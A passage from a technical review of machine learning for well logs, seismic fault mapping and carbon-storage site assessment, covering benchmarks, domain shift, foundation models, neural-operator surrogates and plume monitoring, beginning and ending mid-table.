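| GeoMind | Four datasets, including 11 FORCE wells | By well; for FORCE, 4 training, 2 validation, 5 test | F1 of 0.37 on FORCE | Class probabilities, with no test of calibration |
| ST-KF | 114 FORCE wells, 149 in New Zealand | 66 training, 10 validation, 38 test, with near neighbours kept together | Density error of 0.045 g/cm³ in 20-metre gaps, 0.092 for a whole log | 95% ranges that held 92–93% of true values |
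| GeoLog-Agent | 10 FORCE wells | 8 training, 2 test | R² of 0.96 with half of each log missing, 0.91 with all of it | None |

*WLFM* (Qi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cuts well logs into short pieces and replaces each with the nearest match from a learned list of typical patterns. During pretraining, the model learns to fill in hidden pieces, much as a language model fills in missing words, and to give similar representations to pieces from the same layer in different wells. With labels from only ten wells, its porosity error was about the same as that of an ordinary convolutional network in the main comparison.

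The gain in identifying rock types is less certain. Before fine-tuning, WLFM got 74.1 per cent right and the best competing network 69.9 per cent, but both results had a standard deviation of 4.3 points across training runs. Fine-tuning raised WLFM's accuracy to 78.1 per cent and made it vary much less between runs. Qi and colleagues compared WLFM only with other neural networks, so it is unclear whether boosted trees would have done as well. They acknowledge that the lack of uncertainty estimates restricts WLFM's use where the stakes are high.

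For each short stretch of log, GeoMind uses one tool to find similar stretches in the training wells and another to run a neural network, while a language model describes the trends and proposes a rock type. A final step compares the proposals, checks for implausible switches in rock type, and chooses one. The F1 score combines how often a predicted rock type is right with how much of each type the model finds, and 1 is perfect. On the FORCE wells, GeoMind scored 0.374 and boosted trees alone scored 0.361. When Cheng and colleagues replaced GeoMind's neural network with boosted trees, an older method, the score rose to 0.418, the highest of any GeoMind version on these wells.

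GeoMind classified only 40 per cent of the FORCE test readings correctly, half the contest winner's figure, even though it chose from five rock types instead of 12. It was tested on different wells from the contestants' models, but the most likely reason for the gap is that it was trained on four wells and they were trained on 98. In a harder test, Cheng and colleagues split the FORCE wells into three regions and tested the agent on each after training it on the other two. The F1 score dropped to 0.333. *GeoDecider*, another agent from 2026, uses the same four datasets, so its results add little evidence about other regions.

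GeoMind also writes out reasons for its choices. Cheng and colleagues see this as a way to make decisions traceable, and a geologist could use the reasons to find a mistake. But a fluent explanation could also make a wrong label more convincing. This risk is plausible but not yet documented, since their experiments scored the labels and didn't test how the explanations affect readers.

### Rebuilding logs that are missing

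ST-KF fills a gap in a log by first drawing a straight line between the measured values at either end. A neural network uses the other logs to predict a correction to that line, and a statistical filter then pulls the result towards the measured values near the edges of the gap. The method works well as long as there are measured values nearby. For gaps of one to three readings, the straight line alone is about as good, and the network becomes more useful as the gap gets longer.

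When the whole log is missing, users have only the network's estimate. The typical density error on the contest's blind wells was then 0.092 g/cm³ (about 6 percentage points of porosity), compared with 0.045 (about 3 points) in 20-metre gaps. In New Zealand it was 0.131 (about 8 points). R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a guess no better than the log's average, fell there to between 0.07 and 0.55, depending on the model. The relation between logs evidently changes from basin to basin. Zhang and colleagues checked their 95 per cent ranges on North Sea wells similar to the training wells, but don't report the same check for New Zealand, where users would need it most.

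Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Well-Log Reconstruction with Pre-trained Geological Knowledge*, tried to supply the missing regional knowledge with a language model. Their system, GeoLog-Agent, divides a well into segments about 20 metres long. For each segment, the language model receives the formation's name, a summary of the available logs, and statistics from the training wells. It then estimates the probability of each of six rock groups, and a second network uses those probabilities to generate the density and sonic logs.

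The improvement came from the formation names. With every reading of both target logs missing, R² averaged 0.906 with the names and 0.870 without them, practically the same as for a similar network with no language model (0.871). This is good evidence that the system used geological knowledge, but the test covered only two wells, both in the same North Sea block as one of the training wells. The language model was also given the well's name and may have been trained on public reports about the well, which would be a form of leakage between training and test data.

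The R² of 0.96 for half-missing logs is also too high, because the researchers calculated it over the whole well, including the half they had left in place, which the program copied unchanged. On the missing half alone, R² was between 0.87 and 0.93.

### Errors that look right

A rebuilt log can be wrong without looking odd. Suppose the other logs fit two rocks equally well, one with a density of 2.3 g/cm³ and one with 2.6. A model trained to minimise squared error will predict 2.45, which is wrong for both, but the curve will stay smooth and within the normal range.

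Zhang, Yu and colleagues found a large error of this kind in their comparison. One of their test wells passes through 32 metres of clean sandstone, where sound takes about 340 microseconds to travel a metre. With the sonic log removed, the standard sequence networks predicted values close to 430, the value for the mudstone above, so the reservoir barely showed in their predicted logs. GeoLog-Agent reproduced the sandstone much better, partly because it uses a second network that penalises output unlike a real log. This improved accuracy on average, but it also means that a predicted curve can contain realistic detail that is wrong.

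Thin layers are easier to lose, because a rebuilt log can miss one and still have a low typical error. For example, a 20-metre gap in a log through sandstone might span one cemented layer that is 0.3 metres thick and 0.3 g/cm³ denser than its surroundings. If the layer is continuous, it could stop fluid from moving up or down. A rebuilt log that misses it and is off by 0.02 g/cm³ everywhere else has a typical error of 0.042 g/cm³, slightly better than ST-KF's average for gaps of that length. On real data, Zhang and colleagues found that the remaining errors of all their models were concentrated at sharp boundaries and in thin carbonate layers, and FORCE noted that no contestant had built a proper method for finding thin hard layers. WLFM's errors are easier to spot, because its predicted rock types break into fragments where thin layers alternate.

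Models can fail to predict rare rocks at all. The contest's training data had about 1,700 readings of dolomite, or some 260 metres spread over 98 wells. None of the models that Guarido and colleagues had adjusted to favour rare rocks learned to recognise it. A model that never predicts dolomite loses less than one percentage point of accuracy, and its output looks normal because most wells have little or no dolomite.

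Identifying tuff from well logs can depend heavily on knowing the formation names. In the North Sea, tuff often gives gamma and neutron readings like those of shale. In one of the two test wells, the language model missed every reading in the class made up mainly of tuff when Zhang, Yu and colleagues withheld the formation names, and found 84 per cent when it had them. Those names may not exist in a frontier area, where geologists have not yet worked out which formations a well passes through.

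## Mapping faults, salt and rock layers in seismic images

Between wells, companies depend on the seismic image, which is far too large for anyone to examine point by point. *A Large-scale Benchmark on Geological Fault Delineation Models* (Quesada, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a survey off north-west Australia called Thebe. Its labelled part alone has about 10 billion points, in 1,803 vertical slices of 1,737 by 3,174.

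Interpreters usually start with structure, meaning the faults and the boundaries between layers (horizons). Within this structure, they outline bodies such as salt, buried river channels and caves, and divide the image into seismic facies, areas where the reflections share a pattern. They also estimate rock properties such as impedance and porosity throughout the volume, using well logs for calibration. Later steps build on earlier ones, so an error in the fault map can also make the property estimates wrong. Of the 478 machine-learning papers that Dou and colleagues counted, 36 per cent dealt with properties, 32 per cent with structure and 11 per cent with bodies such as salt and channels.

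Before neural networks, software mainly highlighted places for interpreters to check. Coherence, still a common measure, is how closely each seismic trace matches its neighbours. A fault breaks the layers, so traces on either side of it match poorly, and the mismatch appears as a dark line. The interpreter then decides whether the line is a fault, the edge of a channel or noise.

### How a network marks each point

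A 3D seismic image is a grid of amplitudes. For each point, a convolutional network calculates a weighted sum of the values around it, often the 27 in a 3×3×3 cube, and repeats this over many layers. A common design, the U-Net, first shrinks the image in steps so that each value summarises a wider area. It then enlarges the image and adds back the fine detail from before the shrinking. The wider view helps distinguish a fault from a local glitch, and the fine detail helps locate the fault.

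In fault mapping, the neural network's last layer gives each point a score, s, and the formula 1/(1 + e^−s) turns the score into a number between 0 and 1. The software keeps the points whose number is above a threshold, often 0.5, and may thin them to a narrow surface.

Faults often fill less than 2 per cent of an image, so a network that marked nothing would be right at more than 98 per cent of points. To prevent this, developers make errors on fault points more expensive during training. One common form of the loss, the penalty that training reduces, is

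L = −β Σ log p − (1 − β) Σ log(1 − p)

Here p is the network's output, the first sum covers the fault points, the second covers all other points, and β is the share of points without a fault. If faults fill 2 per cent of the image, β is 0.98 and each fault point counts 49 times as much as each non-fault point.

This weighting pushes the network's output above the true chance of a fault. If points with a certain appearance lie on a fault 20 per cent of the time, the loss is lowest when the network outputs 0.92 for them, and if the true chance is only 2 per cent, the loss is lowest at 0.5. Researchers commonly call the output a fault probability, but it is far too high unless someone corrects for the weighting.

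To score a fault map against labels, researchers often use the Dice coefficient:

D = 2|P ∩ G| / (|P| + |G|)

P is the set of points the network marked and G is the set of labelled points. A perfect match scores 1 and no overlap scores 0. Small position errors lower the score sharply for thin objects. If the labels and predictions are both three points wide, and the network draws every fault two points to one side, Dice is 0.33. With points 25 metres apart, that is a 50-metre error, which might be tolerable. But a network that placed a third of its fault points correctly and scattered the rest through unbroken rock could also score 0.33, and its map would be much less useful.

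### FaultSeg3D and its synthetic rock

In 2019, Xinming Wu and colleagues published FaultSeg3D, which uses no human labels. Their program simulates layered rock, bends it, cuts it with faults and calculates the resulting seismic image. It also adds noise estimated from real surveys and varies the frequency of the signal. Because the program placed the faults, the labels are exact and free of the disagreements in human labels described earlier.

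The dataset has 220 blocks, each 128 points on each side, and Wu's team trained a U-Net on 200 of them. Those 200 blocks contain about 420 million points, roughly 4 per cent as many as the labelled part of Thebe. Even so, the network worked well on several real surveys. Dou and colleagues conclude that fault mapping matured mainly because synthetic data supplied plenty of labels, and that no single network design was responsible.

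The method spread quickly because a software company could train a fault detector without paying geologists to label thousands of slices, then run it immediately on a customer's survey. According to FORCE's *Results of the fault mapping on seismic competition*, many vendors had built similar algorithms into their software by 2020 and were showing very good results at trade shows. The examples usually had clear images and obvious faults.

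Real surveys contain combinations of structure, sediment, noise and processing errors that the program doesn't generate. In the deep part of a survey called Kerry, for example, *FaultSSL* (2023) shows that FaultSeg3D drew disordered faults, while an alternative with cleaner-looking results missed many. The paper also describes labelling two slices of the survey by hand to help its own network with the deeper layers.

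More elaborate synthetic training data may help networks map how faults connect. *GeoFWI3D* (2026) compared two identical networks, one trained on FaultSeg3D and the other on the paper's new dataset, by running both on F3, a survey in the Dutch North Sea. The network trained on FaultSeg3D found isolated, flat pieces of fault, while the other mapped a dense, connected system. Nobody has a correct fault map of F3, so the comparison only suggests that the connected result is more accurate.

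### The FORCE 2020 fault contest

FORCE, which organised the rock-type contest on Norwegian wells in the same year, wanted to know how well the new fault detectors would work on poorer data. It gave contestants a survey of the Ichthys field off north-west Australia for training, and synthetic fault models from Schlumberger and Equinor. The test survey, Adele, was only 15 to 20 kilometres away.

Eighty teams signed up for the FORCE competition and five submitted a valid result. Nineteen geoscientists who regularly worked with seismic data rated the results from 1 to 10 for usefulness in interpretation. The winner, Sparveon, scored 4.12, ahead of Equinor and Woodside. FORCE also ran some vendors' proprietary software outside the competition, and the judges rated its results slightly higher.

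Sparveon's map captured large regional faults that every other team and vendor had failed to map properly, but the faults appeared so thick that their exact position was hard to determine. Equinor found more of the small faults but did not produce consistent fault planes. FORCE wondered whether the survey was too difficult or the technology too immature, and the contest results don't show which. They also include no rating for a human interpretation of Adele, so it is unclear how far 4.12 was from an expert's rating. The networks are now more than six years old.

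### Moving a model to another survey

Domain shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. Quesada and colleagues measured its effects on fault mapping with eight network designs and three datasets: FaultSeg3D, Thebe, and CRACKS, the hand-labelled slices of F3 described earlier. CRACKS supplied three sets of labels of different quality, which made five training sets. The researchers trained each network on one set and then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on one of the five, which gives 200 combinations. They tested the results on slices or blocks kept out of training.

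They also thinned the human labels to match the synthetic ones, because thick labels make a high Dice score easier to reach. These are the scores for one design, a U-Net:

| Training data | Tested on FaultSeg3D | Tested on CRACKS | Tested on Thebe |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaultSeg3D | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| CRACKS | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.001 |
| Thebe | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| FaultSeg3D, then CRACKS | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
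| FaultSeg3D, then Thebe | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| CRACKS, then FaultSeg3D | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| All three together | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

The network trained only on synthetic data lost more than half its score when tested on CRACKS and nine-tenths when tested on Thebe. The network trained on CRACKS found almost no faults on Thebe that matched the labels. Scores on the two real surveys were low even when the training slices came from the same survey. Doubtful labels probably explain some of the low scores, since the geophysicist who labelled CRACKS was unsure of most of the faults.

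Training first on synthetic data raised the CRACKS score from 0.33 to 0.38, a difference within the spread the researchers report, and did not help on Thebe. But they had 340 labelled slices of CRACKS and 400 of Thebe for training. Synthetic data could help more on a new survey, where a company may have only a few labelled slices.

Thebe's amplitudes vary only about a tenth as much as those in the other two datasets, and Quesada and colleagues suggest that rescaling the images differently before training could reduce the mismatch. Some of the measured domain shift may therefore come from data preparation, and geology may not be the main reason Thebe is so different. Data preparation is much easier to fix than a lack of suitable training examples.

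Fine-tuning also made networks worse on data they had trained on earlier, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. The U-Net++ network scored 0.34 on CRACKS before fine-tuning on Thebe and 0.12 afterwards. The researchers put the largest loss at 75 per cent, but their U-Net lost about 90 per cent, falling from 0.33 to 0.03 on CRACKS after fine-tuning on FaultSeg3D, a dataset they describe as similar. Forgetting does little harm if a company keeps the old version of a model for its old surveys, but it becomes a problem when people use one shared model for many surveys and update it for the latest.

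The benchmark tests two methods that adapt a network by making the old and new data look more alike to it. When the network moved from FaultSeg3D to Thebe, these methods scored 0.28 and 0.32, compared with 0.16 for fine-tuning. On CRACKS, they scored 0.14 and 0.16, compared with 0.38 for fine-tuning. Quesada and colleagues conclude that adaptation helps when datasets differ greatly and can hurt when they are alike. The comparison is imperfect because they describe using a smaller U-Net for adaptation, while the fine-tuning scores match those of the larger one in the table. The better adaptation score on Thebe, 0.32, is also well above the 0.18 that the larger network scored after training on Thebe itself, so the choice of network may account for part of the gain.

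Networks also reproduced the style of their latest training data. When trained and tested on Thebe, they drew 1.6 times the labelled length of fault, in 3.3 times the labelled number of pieces. After further training on CRACKS, where the faults are short and jagged, they drew only 0.56 times the labelled length on Thebe, in four times the labelled number of pieces. When the second dataset was FaultSeg3D instead, they drew 0.7 times the labelled length, in five times the labelled number of pieces. A company that looked only at the map might mistake this fragmentation for a feature of the local geology.

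Synthetic tests can hide such weaknesses if their images are too simple. *SeisMark*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, combines computer-generated geology, where the faults are known, with textures that imitate specific real surveys. A diffusion model, a type of AI used to generate pictures, supplies the textures. An older fault detector performed much worse on these images, while a modern design still performed well. This suggests that newer networks are more robust to a change of survey, although the textures are still imitations.

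### Foundation models for seismic images

Foundation models for seismic images, like those for well logs, learn first from unlabelled data. *The NCS-Model* (Ordoñez, Forgaard and colleagues, 2026), from the Norwegian Computing Center, Equinor and Aker BP, describes the most fully documented recent example. The team used 829 seismic volumes from Norway's public archive, 27 terabytes in all. They hid 85 per cent of each image and trained the network to fill in the missing patches.

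They compared three versions of the network. One takes single slices as input, one takes 3D blocks, and one, which they call 2.5D, takes four vertical slices through the same place at different angles. The trained network converts each patch into 768 numbers, called its embedding, and patches that look alike should get similar numbers. A very simple classifier can then label patches from their embeddings. To decide whether a patch is salt, for example, it finds the five labelled patches with the most similar embeddings and takes a majority vote.

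The tests covered salt, layered rock units, sand injectites (sand forced into cracks in other rock), flat spots that may mark the surface between two fluids, and rock units in Penobscot, a survey outside Norway. In four of the five, the classifier received only 100 labelled points per category. The 2.5D version scored highest on average and on Penobscot. DINOv3, a general model trained on ordinary photographs, scored highest on salt, though the differences there were too small to mean much. Large salt bodies seem fairly easy to outline once a few local labels are available. In 2017, Waldeland and Solberg trained a network on one labelled slice and used it to classify salt in the whole volume.

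None of the five tests measured fault mapping. Ordoñez and colleagues show faults only in a demonstration of similarity search. An interpreter clicks on a few examples, and the software averages their embeddings and highlights everything similar in the volume within seconds. The highlighted faults formed connected networks, but the researchers did not score them. They warn that the tests do not establish whether the model can detect fine structures. Each patch is 16 points across, or 400 metres if the points are 25 metres apart, and a small fault occupies little of that. The Norwegian test surveys may overlap with the training data, so Penobscot is the only test that clearly used a survey the model had not seen.

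It is uncertain whether more data and larger models will solve these problems. Sansal, Lasscock and Valenciano reported in 2025 that both improve performance, but they were assessing the models of their own company, TGS, which sells seismic data. The Norwegian study does not settle the question because it never varied the amount of data or the size of the model separately. Its 3D version did worse on average than its 2.5D one, but memory limits forced the team to give the 3D version only 40 per cent of each block.

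The Geological Everything Model, which Dou and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes clicks, boxes or well logs as instructions along with the image. The same model can outline a fault or a channel, or estimate a rock property. This gives the interpreter a quick way to correct the result. According to Dou's own review, such models still need longer trials in practice. The review does not test them against smaller networks because their training data are often undisclosed.

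### What works without retraining

The same review comes with CIG-Bench, a set of synthetic test images and reference models. In the fault test, the original FaultSeg3D network had an overlap score equivalent to a Dice of 0.74, and the best new network reached 0.85. These figures are much higher than the 0.16 that a U-Net trained on FaultSeg3D scored on CRACKS. The two tests differ in their networks and label widths, and also in the task, because CIG-Bench tests only on synthetic images. The new network also had an advantage over the networks it was compared with, because it was trained on images from the same generator as the test images. Dou and colleagues say that the scores rank methods but do not predict their performance in the field.

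The evidence for real surveys comes from the literature and visual examples. Most models need further training on a new survey to reach acceptable accuracy. The main exception is mapping shallow faults.

| Task | Use on a new survey without retraining | Typical problems |
|---|---|---|
| Faults | Often works for shallow faults in clear images | Deep faults, branching sideways-slipping faults, noisy data |
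| Layer boundaries | Works better when the model dates every point than when it follows a few boundaries | Strongly deformed rock, and surfaces where erosion has removed layers |
| Salt | Training on synthetic data alone works less well than for faults | Salt bodies vary greatly in shape and can resemble other rock |
| Channels | Unreliable | Missed, broken or false channels |
| Facies | No standard categories to carry over | Different surveys and interpreters define facies differently |
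| Rock properties | Usually limited to the survey used for training | Natural radioactivity, resistivity and rock type, which have a weak or indirect link to the echoes |

To date every point, the model estimates its relative geological time, a number that increases from younger to older rock. A layer boundary is a surface where this number stays the same, and a fault appears as a sudden jump in it. Because the model handles all the layers together, it can keep them in order. A tracker that follows one reflection lacks this safeguard and can slip onto a neighbouring layer when it crosses a fault.

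More local wells improve property estimates, even in ideal conditions. On synthetic volumes, each covering 328 square kilometres, the CIG-Bench model reached an R² of 0.75 with four well logs and 0.86 with 25. A storage site with a single well would provide much less well data for such a model.

Dou and colleagues therefore expect software to draw a first version and people to correct it where it is least certain. This is realistic for a few large faults, but correcting hundreds of small, intersecting ones could use up much of the time saved.

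### Errors that matter for a well or a seal

Networks most often miss faults that are small or deep, but even a small fault can be important. If a fault moves one side of a 15-metre-thick sandstone down by 20 metres, the two halves no longer touch. That movement is below the usual 25-metre resolution limit, so the fault may look like little more than a bend in the image. An oil company that misses it may find that its well drains only half the field. In a storage site, the same fault could stop carbon dioxide from spreading, so pressure would build up faster than planned.

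False faults come mostly from noise and processing. The layout of sound sources and receivers can leave a regular pattern in the image, called an acquisition footprint, and a network may draw faults along it. Badly imaged rock around and beneath salt also produces false faults. These errors are costly and can lead a company to move a well or turn down a good storage site. People are more likely to catch a false fault than a missed one, because they can see a suspicious line on the map and check it.

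Breaks in a fault plane are harder to detect from a score. Suppose a fault four kilometres long completely separates two parts of a reservoir, and the network maps it perfectly except for two gaps of 100 metres. The map contains 95 per cent of the fault, and its Dice score is 0.97. If the company uses this map in a flow model without correcting it, the model will let oil or carbon dioxide pass through the gaps and treat the two compartments as one. Lowering the threshold may close the gaps but will also add false faults. Dou and colleagues recommend scoring whether faults connect correctly, because point-by-point measures barely reflect this.

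A misplaced salt boundary causes depth errors, because sound travels through salt at about 4,500 metres per second, faster than through most sediment. If a network labels 300 metres of salt as sediment with a velocity of 3,000 metres per second, the calculated thickness is 200 metres. Everything beneath the salt, including the well's target, then appears 100 metres too shallow.

For a storage seal, the empty parts of a fault map matter as much as the faults. An area may be empty because the rock is unbroken or because the image is too poor for the network to detect anything, and a plain fault map looks the same in both cases. Gas chimneys, which are columns of disturbed reflections where gas has risen through the rock, are another possible leak path and direct evidence that a seal may have leaked before. *SIGMA* (2026) introduced a synthetic dataset with labelled chimneys and reported that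 existing methods struggled to detect them and generalised poorly to real images. Chimneys therefore need a separate search even when the fault map is clean, and for now that search still requires a person.

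## Assessing a site for carbon storage

A company that wants to store carbon dioxide uses well logs, seismic maps and flow calculations to assess how much the rock can hold (capacity), how fast wells can inject the gas without raising the pressure too far (injectivity), and whether the gas will stay in place (containment). These factors affect each other. For example, a fault that blocks flow may help to contain the gas, but it also makes the pressure rise faster.

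### How much the rock can hold

The usual first estimate is a volume calculation:

M = A · h · φ · ρ · E

M is the mass of carbon dioxide, A the area of the storage rock, h its thickness, φ its porosity and ρ the density of carbon dioxide at that depth. E is the efficiency factor, the share of the pore space that the carbon dioxide will fill, which is usually a few per cent at most. It is low because the carbon dioxide has to displace the salty water already in the pores, and because carbon dioxide is lighter than water, so much of it spreads in a thin sheet along the top of the rock.

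The Utsira sandstone at Sleipner, a gas field in the Norwegian North Sea, provides realistic numbers. Paasch (2015), who presented the site for its operator Statoil (now Equinor), describes the sandstone as about 200 metres thick, 98 per cent sand, and 35 to 40 per cent pore space. Suppose a company assesses 100 square kilometres of similar rock, with a porosity of 37 per cent and a carbon dioxide density of 700 kilograms per cubic metre. The pores have a volume of 7.3 billion cubic metres and would hold 5.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide if completely filled. The site would hold about 50 million tonnes at an efficiency of 1 per cent, 100 million at 2 per cent, and 200 million at 4 per cent.

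Machine learning can improve the estimates of thickness and porosity, but in this example those estimates matter less than E. A porosity error of three percentage points, typical for a density log rebuilt across a 20-metre gap, changes the result by 8 per cent, while doubling E doubles the result. No log or seismic image measures E directly, so engineers estimate it from flow simulations or experience at other sites. A detailed porosity map can therefore make a capacity estimate look more certain than it is.

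Companies announce large storage capacities long before injection can test them. In October 2026 Australia declared the West Peron formation, off its northern coast, suitable for storage, according to Asian Oil and Gas' *Inpex-Led Bonaparte CCS Project Gets Australian Offshore Storage Approval* (2026). The operator, Inpex, plans to inject up to 443 million tonnes of CO2 there over a period of up to 35 years if it gets the remaining approvals. Injecting the full amount over 35 years would average 12.7 million tonnes a year, almost ten times what the Gorgon project in Western Australia stored in 2024–25.

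### How fast the rock can take it

The injection rate of a well is roughly

q = J · (p_well − p_rock)

J is the injectivity index, which is high where the rock is thick and fluid flows through it easily. The pressure in the well, p_well, must stay below the level that would fracture the seal above. If a well can safely run at 100 bar above the rock's original pressure, its maximum injection rate halves once the pressure in the surrounding rock has risen by 50 bar.

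How quickly that happens depends on how much rock is connected to the well. Water and rock compress very little, together typically freeing about one ten-thousandth of the pore volume per bar of added pressure. If faults closed off the example's 100 square kilometres on every side, and the average pressure could rise by 50 bar, compression would free only 0.5 per cent of the pore volume, enough for 25 million tonnes, or a quarter of the first estimate. An interpreter who missed those faults would overstate the capacity fourfold, even with perfect figures for thickness and porosity. The operator could make more room by pumping water out, but this takes extra wells and equipment.

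GEO ExPro's *The race for pressure space* says pressure build-up will ultimately determine how much a saline aquifer (a rock full of salty water) can store. A speaker from Denmark's Nini West project disclosed its pressures when asked after a talk, but a speaker from Norway's Northern Lights told the article's writer that he could not share that project's. Without such data, outsiders can't tell whether a site is performing as planned.

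### Where the gas could escape

Carbon dioxide rises through the water until it reaches a seal, a rock whose pores are too fine for it to enter. It can get past the seal along a fault or fracture, through a place where the seal is thin or missing, or up a well. In its *Administrative Order on Consent* (2024) for a site in Decatur, Illinois, the US Environmental Protection Agency told the operator to consider faults, fractures and "artificial penetrations", which include old wells and mines.

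Neural networks help map faults and seals, although they tend to miss small faults. Thin seals are a more basic problem. Eight layers of shale divide the sandstone at Sleipner, and seven of them are only about 1 to 2 metres thick, according to *Bayesian inversion of multilayer CO2 migration from seismic plume observations* (2026). The resolution limit of seismic data is usually at least 10 metres, so a network cannot outline such layers from the image alone and has to infer them from well data or from patterns in its training data.

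Old wells can be hard to find because some predate good records. In central Illinois, an ethanol producer wants to store 90 million tons of carbon dioxide near an abandoned oil well from the 1940s. *Residents say Illinois has a literal hole in a plan to bury* (Ramirez-Franco, 2026) reports concern that the gas could escape through the well. Machine learning can help find such wells, for example by detecting well symbols on scanned maps or the magnetic signal of buried steel pipe. But this kind of search finds only wells that left one of these traces, so an empty result doesn't prove that a site has no wells.

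### Fast substitutes for flow simulators

Engineers use a flow simulator to predict pressure and the spread of the gas. It divides the rock into cells and calculates how carbon dioxide and water move between them at each time step. Large models take hours to days per run on a computer cluster, and a study of uncertainty may need 1,000 to 100,000 runs, according to *Sequential Physics-Constrained Neural Operator Forward Modeling for the Norne Reservoir System* (2026).

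Researchers are trying to replace most of these runs with a neural operator, a network that turns a whole map of rock properties into a whole map of pressure or carbon dioxide. They first generate many possible versions of the rock, m₁ to m_N, and run the simulator on each to get results s₁ to s_N. Then they adjust the network, G, to reduce the average mismatch:

L = (1/N) Σ ‖G(mᵢ) − sᵢ‖²

Finally, they compare the network's output with simulator runs they kept out of training.

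In a common design, the Fourier neural operator, each layer updates the value v at every point x like this:

v_new(x) = σ( W·v(x) + F⁻¹[R·F(v)](x) )

F rewrites the map as a sum of waves, R holds learned weights for the longest waves, and F⁻¹ turns the result back into a map. W is a learned weight for the point itself, and σ is a simple function that lets the network represent relationships that are not straight lines. Because long waves cover the whole map, a change at the well can affect distant points within one layer. This suits pressure, which spreads widely. The edge of a plume (the body of injected gas) is sharp and needs finer detail, so *Function-Space Decoupled Diffusion for Forward and Inverse Modeling* (2026) adds a second path for local patterns.

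Training also penalizes a physics-informed neural operator when its output breaks the flow equations. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) presents both kinds for a 3D oil reservoir simulated over 2,340 days. Both had an R² above 0.95 throughout for pressure and saturation (the share of pore space a fluid fills).

A trained network can save a great deal of time. If a simulator takes ten hours per run, 1,000 runs take almost 14 months on one machine, while a network that needs one second per prediction finishes in 17 minutes. But the network must first be trained on simulator runs, and 100 of those would take six weeks at the same speed. It is therefore worth training only when engineers need many more predictions than training runs. *A Comparative Study of Deep Learning Models for Geological Carbon Sequestration* (2026) notes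 in its review of earlier designs that some networks also accept the injection rate and duration as inputs. An operator can use one such network to compare several plans.

Most of the recent tests compare networks with simulators, not with measurements from real sites. The network in *Function-Space Decoupled Diffusion* learned from 12,000 simulations of 30 years of injection and was tested on 1,500 more. All describe an aquifer that is the same in every direction around the well, so none can include a fault on one side. *A Trainable-by-Parts Operator Learning Framework* (2026) uses a model of a real site, the first storage project at Decatur, with 1.7 million cells and monthly results for 50 months. It had only 100 simulations for training and testing, all based on a single study of the site's geology. *Neural Operators for Mathematical Modeling of Transient Fluid Flow* (2025) reports a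 close match for pressure in an underground gas store, but also compares against a simulator.

A network's accuracy can also depend on how far ahead it predicts. *Towards Fast GNN Surrogates for CO2 Migration in Complex Geological Formations* (2026) found that its network closely matched the reference late in a simulation, when carbon dioxide was mostly dissolving into the water. The network started from the state at 405,000 seconds and predicted the state 900 seconds later. A storage forecast has to stay accurate for decades, and small errors can build up when a network uses its own output as the next input.

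Researchers can check a learned flow model against real fluid in the laboratory. *Learning and Inferring Multiphase Flow Dynamics in Porous Media* (2026) applies such a model to FluidFlower, an experiment in which researchers inject carbon dioxide into a tank of layered sand. They can watch where the gas goes, which nobody can do two kilometres underground. But they built the layers, so the test leaves out the hardest part of assessing a site, which is uncertainty about the geology.

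A fast substitute is limited by the range of geologies in its training runs. Suppose an engineer trains one only on aquifers that are open at the sides, then uses it on the closed compartment described earlier. Pressure never rose that fast in the training examples, so the network will probably predict a slow rise. Test runs from the same set of open aquifers would not reveal the problem, and R² could stay above 0.95. Running the network 100,000 times would only give a smooth range of outcomes for open aquifers, and the true outcome could lie far outside it. This risk is inferred from how such networks are trained, not from a documented failure at a storage site. A slow simulator would also miss the fast rise if engineers never gave it a closed compartment, but it would calculate the pressure correctly once they did.

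### Following the plume

After injection starts, operators repeat the seismic survey and subtract the first image from the new one. Carbon dioxide changes the strength of the echoes and slows the sound, so echoes from below the gas arrive later. At Sleipner, the echo strengths and the delays gave what Paasch calls "two very different pictures" of how the plume had thickened. Gravity measurements at the seafloor suggested that the plume was growing mainly in the centre, which agreed better with the delays.

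Part of the difference between two surveys comes from the position of the sound source rather than the gas, because ships never put the source in exactly the same places twice. In the *Waves 2026 Book of Abstracts* (2026), researchers from Inria, TotalEnergies and the University of Pau propose a neural network to deal with this. It builds on an autoencoder, which compresses recordings and then reconstructs them, and adds attention, which lets the network relate distant parts of a recording to each other.

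Other researchers use generative models to produce many possible plumes and keep those that fit the data. *Bayesian Full-waveform Monitoring of CO2 Storage with Fluid-flow Priors via Generative Modeling* (2025) bases its prior on the physics of fluid flow, so the candidates behave like real plumes, and tests the method on a simulated plume. *Generative Latent Diffusion Model for Inverse Modeling and Uncertainty Analysis* (2025) infers both the plume and how easily fluid flows through the rock, using a simulation of Sleipner. Even with observations only once a year, the method recovered the rock's properties with small errors near the edges. Seismic data located the gas most precisely, and data from 18 monitoring wells reduced the uncertainty considerably.

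The Sleipner simulation in that test has a single layer because it was built mainly to study sideways movement. The real site has nine main layers of sand, and gas had reached the top one by the first repeat survey in 1999, three years after injection began. The site's behaviour remains hard to explain. In *Bayesian inversion of multilayer CO2 migration*, the observed outlines of the plume do not line up with the high points of the shale layers, where rising gas should collect. The paper suggests that errors in the seismic image may be the cause. A generative model with a built-in assumption that gas collects at high points could move the plume there and produce a more convincing picture, whether or not the gas is there. *Generative AI and Diffusion Models in Geophysics* (Lu, 2026), a survey of generative models, finds the evidence weakest for calibrated uncertainty in field-scale decisions.

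Each monitoring method also has a detection limit. Paasch puts the limit for the gravity surveys at about 1 million tonnes for gas 800 metres down. A leak of 4,000 tonnes, roughly the upper estimate for Decatur, is 250 times smaller, so no way of processing the gravity data would be likely to find it.

### What happened at five sites

Records from five well-known projects show where experts' expectations were wrong. The operators and regulators attribute the problems to rock, wells and equipment, and machine learning is not reported to have contributed to any of them.

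| Site | Expectation | Outcome | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipner, Norway, from 1996 | Gas stays in the Utsira sandstone | It stayed, but thin shales shaped the plume in ways that were hard to model | No reported loss |
| Snøhvit, Norway, from 2008 | Storage in the Tubåen formation | Pressure rose too fast, and injection there ended in 2011 | Work on the well; most of the formation's expected capacity |
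| In Salah, Algeria, from 2004 | Up to 17 million tonnes | Operators suspended injection in 2011 after almost 4 million | Over $100 million invested |
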